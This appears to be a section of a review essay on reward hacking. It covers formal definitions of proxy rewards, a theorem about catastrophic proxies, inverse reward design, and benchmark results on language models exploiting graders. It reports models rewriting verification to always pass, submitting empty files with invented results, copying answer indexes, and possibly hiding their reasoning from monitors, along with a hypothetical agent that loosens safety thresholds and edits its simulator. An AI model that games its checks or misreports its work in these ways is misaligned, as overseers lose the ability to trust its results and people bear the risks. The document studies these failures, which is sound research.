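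The theorem doesn't show that every proxy leads to bad behaviour. For example, the best policy under the attic-and-bedroom reward still cleans at least two of the three rooms. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts good behaviours that training would never find. An agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward undervalues that. Skalse and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment in which Pan and colleagues wrote flawed rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

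*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what designers worry about. It starts from a reference policy, such as the one already in use, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking then means that

T(best policy under the proxy) < T(reference policy)

where T is the true expected return, as before. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this is less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues. If the reference robot cleans each room half the time, it earns 1.5 on average. The attic-and-bedroom reward passes, because its best policies earn at least 2. The attic-only reward can fail, because a robot that cleans just the attic earns 1.

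### How much a designer would have to specify

Most known exploits are harmless, and designers can usually fix each one after finding it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that fixing exploits as they are found won't be enough for very capable agents. They imagine a coding agent that runs software for a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes raise the risk of a huge blackout. A designer could forbid both actions, but the list of possible failures is too long to write down in advance.

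Their theorem concerns "consequentialist" rewards, which depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent reached it. The designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The theorem compares the result with two baselines:

- **V₀** is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe.
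- **V̄** is the best expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximises a reward that contains no information about the designer's wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the world in some arbitrary way.

Marklund and colleagues are interested in cases where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is much higher. They call a result catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold V† between the two. To stay above that threshold, the proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward, measured in bits:

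information ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

D(a, b) = a·log₂(a/b) + (1 − a)·log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the case that defines V̄. A capable agent that tried to bring about a given outcome would succeed with some probability, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the largest of these probabilities across all outcomes.

Roughly, D grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, and 1/p is the number of safe outcomes the designer has to identify. The designer has to identify more than one because the agent needs an alternative if an outcome turns out to be impossible.

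The size of the bound depends heavily on the inputs. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 and p at one in a billion, it is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not much data by current standards. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive amount by supposing that one outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the designer needs millions or billions of them. For D to reach one terabyte with the same V†, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 2 to the power of −16 trillion. Values that small can arise if outcomes are long strings of raw data and nearly all strings are worthless, but nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

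The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. Human preferences aren't independent in this way. A second theorem allows known groups of outcomes that all have the same reward, and p then refers to reaching any outcome in a group. If "the power stays on" were one group, a capable agent could almost always reach it, and the factor 1/p would be close to 1. Marklund and colleagues expect generalisation to help little, but their argument assumes that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable. That assumption seems to be the weakest step in applying the theorem to real systems.

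A third theorem shows that a flawed proxy can still be useful if the agent optimises it only to a limited degree. However little information the designer provides, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure give a better result than V₀, as long as the best uninformed policies don't all turn out equally good. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to its pretrained version or by stopping training early. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right level, and limiting optimisation also limits what the agent can achieve.

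### Treating the written reward as evidence

An alternative to writing a better reward is to build an agent that doesn't take the reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers write rewards with particular situations in mind. Its agent therefore treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the training environment.

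In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it. The robot later encounters lava between itself and the target.

The method describes each path by a list of features φ, such as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses. A reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature. Given the weights w̃ that Alice wrote, the probability that her true weights are w is

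P(w | w̃, training environment) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the reward Alice wrote. φ̃ is the average list of features when a robot follows her written reward in the training environment, so w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were true. β is how good a designer Alice is assumed to be. Z(w) adjusts for how well the other rewards she could have written would have done.

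The training environment has no lava, so φ̃ contains zero lava squares. Changing the lava weight then makes no difference to w·φ̃ or Z(w), and Alice's reward provides no evidence about lava. Suppose the target is worth 20, each step subtracts 1, and three lava weights are equally likely. The short path takes 5 steps, 2 of them on lava, and the detour takes 9:

| True value of a lava square | Short path | Detour |
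|---|---|---|
| +10 | 35 | 11 |
| 0 | 15 | 11 |
| −10 | −5 | 11 |
| Average | 15 | 11 |

A robot that follows the written reward takes the short path, and so does one that maximises the average. Uncertainty alone doesn't protect the robot, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the path with the best worst case, which is the detour. They acknowledge that the robot would also avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen one.

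In their simulated grids, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. In another test, two sensors always agreed during training, much as the coin and the end wall always appeared together in CoinRun. When lava appeared, one sensor's reading matched the target and the other's matched grass. The robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed. Both kinds of robot did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the robots that took the reward literally. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to explain behaviour based on the classifier's labels with a weighted sum of the raw sensor readings, which is a harder inference.

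The method assumes that, apart from random errors, the designer writes a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Many participants in the Hungry Thirsty experiment didn't do this. One wrote a reward under which the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. A robot using inverse reward design would take this as evidence that the person wanted it to stand there. Lowering β would make the robot give the written reward less weight, but it would also learn less from good rewards.

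Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested only small grids and rewards that are weighted sums. The agent's list of possible rewards also has to include something close to the true one. They suggest that the agent ask the designer about cases it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues also recommend that agents ask questions and receive continuing feedback. Their theorem doesn't cover agents whose objective changes in response.

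### Models that know the intention

Alice's robot lacked information about what she wanted. Language models have far more of this information, and written instructions can supply the rest. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces a test that METR published in June 2025. It measured how often reward hacking occurred under different instructions:

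| Addition to the prompt | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Rogero doesn't give the number of attempts, so the differences between rows may be due to chance. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* used four scenarios, three adapted from tests by METR and Palisade Research. OpenAI's o3 exploited them most, often after being told not to, though all the judgments came from a single model prompt.

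Rogero reports that models sometimes refer to an instruction in their written reasoning and then break it, so a failure to recognise their own behaviour as cheating doesn't explain every case. In one excerpt from training at OpenAI, a model wrote, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." A model that knows what the designer wants may still not do it, since training may have rewarded something else.

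Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. Thaman gave 13 models four kinds of multi-step task, such as analysing logs and speeding up code, with ten versions of each. Some tasks formed chains, in which each step needs the previous result. The prompt did not mention cheating. Software checked the answers separately and searched the logs for six kinds of exploit.

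In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the checking script, saw that the script never loaded the model, and submitted an empty file with invented results. In another, o3 found an index containing the answers and copied them instead of searching a large log. The benchmark counts this as an exploit, although the instructions didn't forbid using the index. Some of the recorded exploits are therefore more clearly wrong than others.

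Each task also had a harder version, with more data or tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. Results for 6 of the 13 models were:

| Model | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

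DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero exploited tasks in all four families far more often than V3 did. Thaman calls this strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with exploitation, but the models' later training differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed the same pattern, though those comparisons are less controlled.

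Improving the environment by protecting the grader's files, checking each step and restricting access reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% against 82.8%). This supports the engineering view, at least for known exploits and models from 2024 and 2025. But every model exploited the harder tasks more often, which suggests that agents turn to shortcuts when they struggle to complete a task legitimately. If so, a more capable agent might cheat less on a given task but just as much overall, because people would give it harder tasks.

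Newer results are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites an analysis by the software company Cursor in which they generally did, except for GPT models. ImpossibleBench found a similar trend except for Claude models, while SpecBench found the opposite trend. Cheating also depends heavily on the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits on Thaman's standard tasks, but METR reported in 2026 that its successor, Opus 4.6, tried to exploit an early version of another benchmark in about 80% of attempts.

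Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploits by models whose reasoning was visible, so reading the reasoning can help developers find exploits. It would miss the other 28%, though, and Rogero warns that using this check in the training reward can teach models to hide their reasoning while still cheating.

### Whether a trained agent seeks reward

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training a model on reward doesn't imply that the model seeks reward, so these results may have another explanation. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. For example, an agent trained to get pizza would be a reward optimizer if it reliably gave up the pizza to get the reward.

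Turner's argument builds on the earlier point that in many methods, reward adjusts the policy but is never an input to it. Reward makes some behaviours more likely, so the trained agent may pursue pizza, follow a habit or do something else that earned reward in the past. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment, such as PPO. It does not cover agents that plan by searching for actions with high predicted reward. Critics argue that current models do pursue reward, citing language models that exploit graders.

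Rogero describes a July 2026 test of this question. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grading software preferred, then examined cases where those preferences conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader's preferences, increasingly so as training progressed. This is evidence that at least one model had learned to care about graders in particular, not just to repeat behaviours that had worked. Inoculation prompting is evidence for the opposite view, since changing the prompt changed what models learned from the same exploits and reward.

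Even if Turner is right, the corridor robot can still learn to jump into the pit, so designers still need to check which behaviour earns the most reward. Turner's view changes the prediction for situations outside training. A reward optimizer would look for a way to control any new grader, while an agent with learned habits might repeat an old exploit even when nobody is scoring it. The catastrophe theorem assumes an agent that maximises the proxy, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether the theorem applies to a trained model that only behaves as if it were maximising something.

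On Turner's view, a good reward reinforces the right behaviour in the situations that come up in training. It doesn't have to be safe for an agent to maximise without limit, but the designer still has to know what those situations are and what the agent can do in them. A common plan is to write an objective that captures nearly everything people want, then train an agent to care only about that objective. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarises Turner's objection that each step of this plan adds a serious difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.
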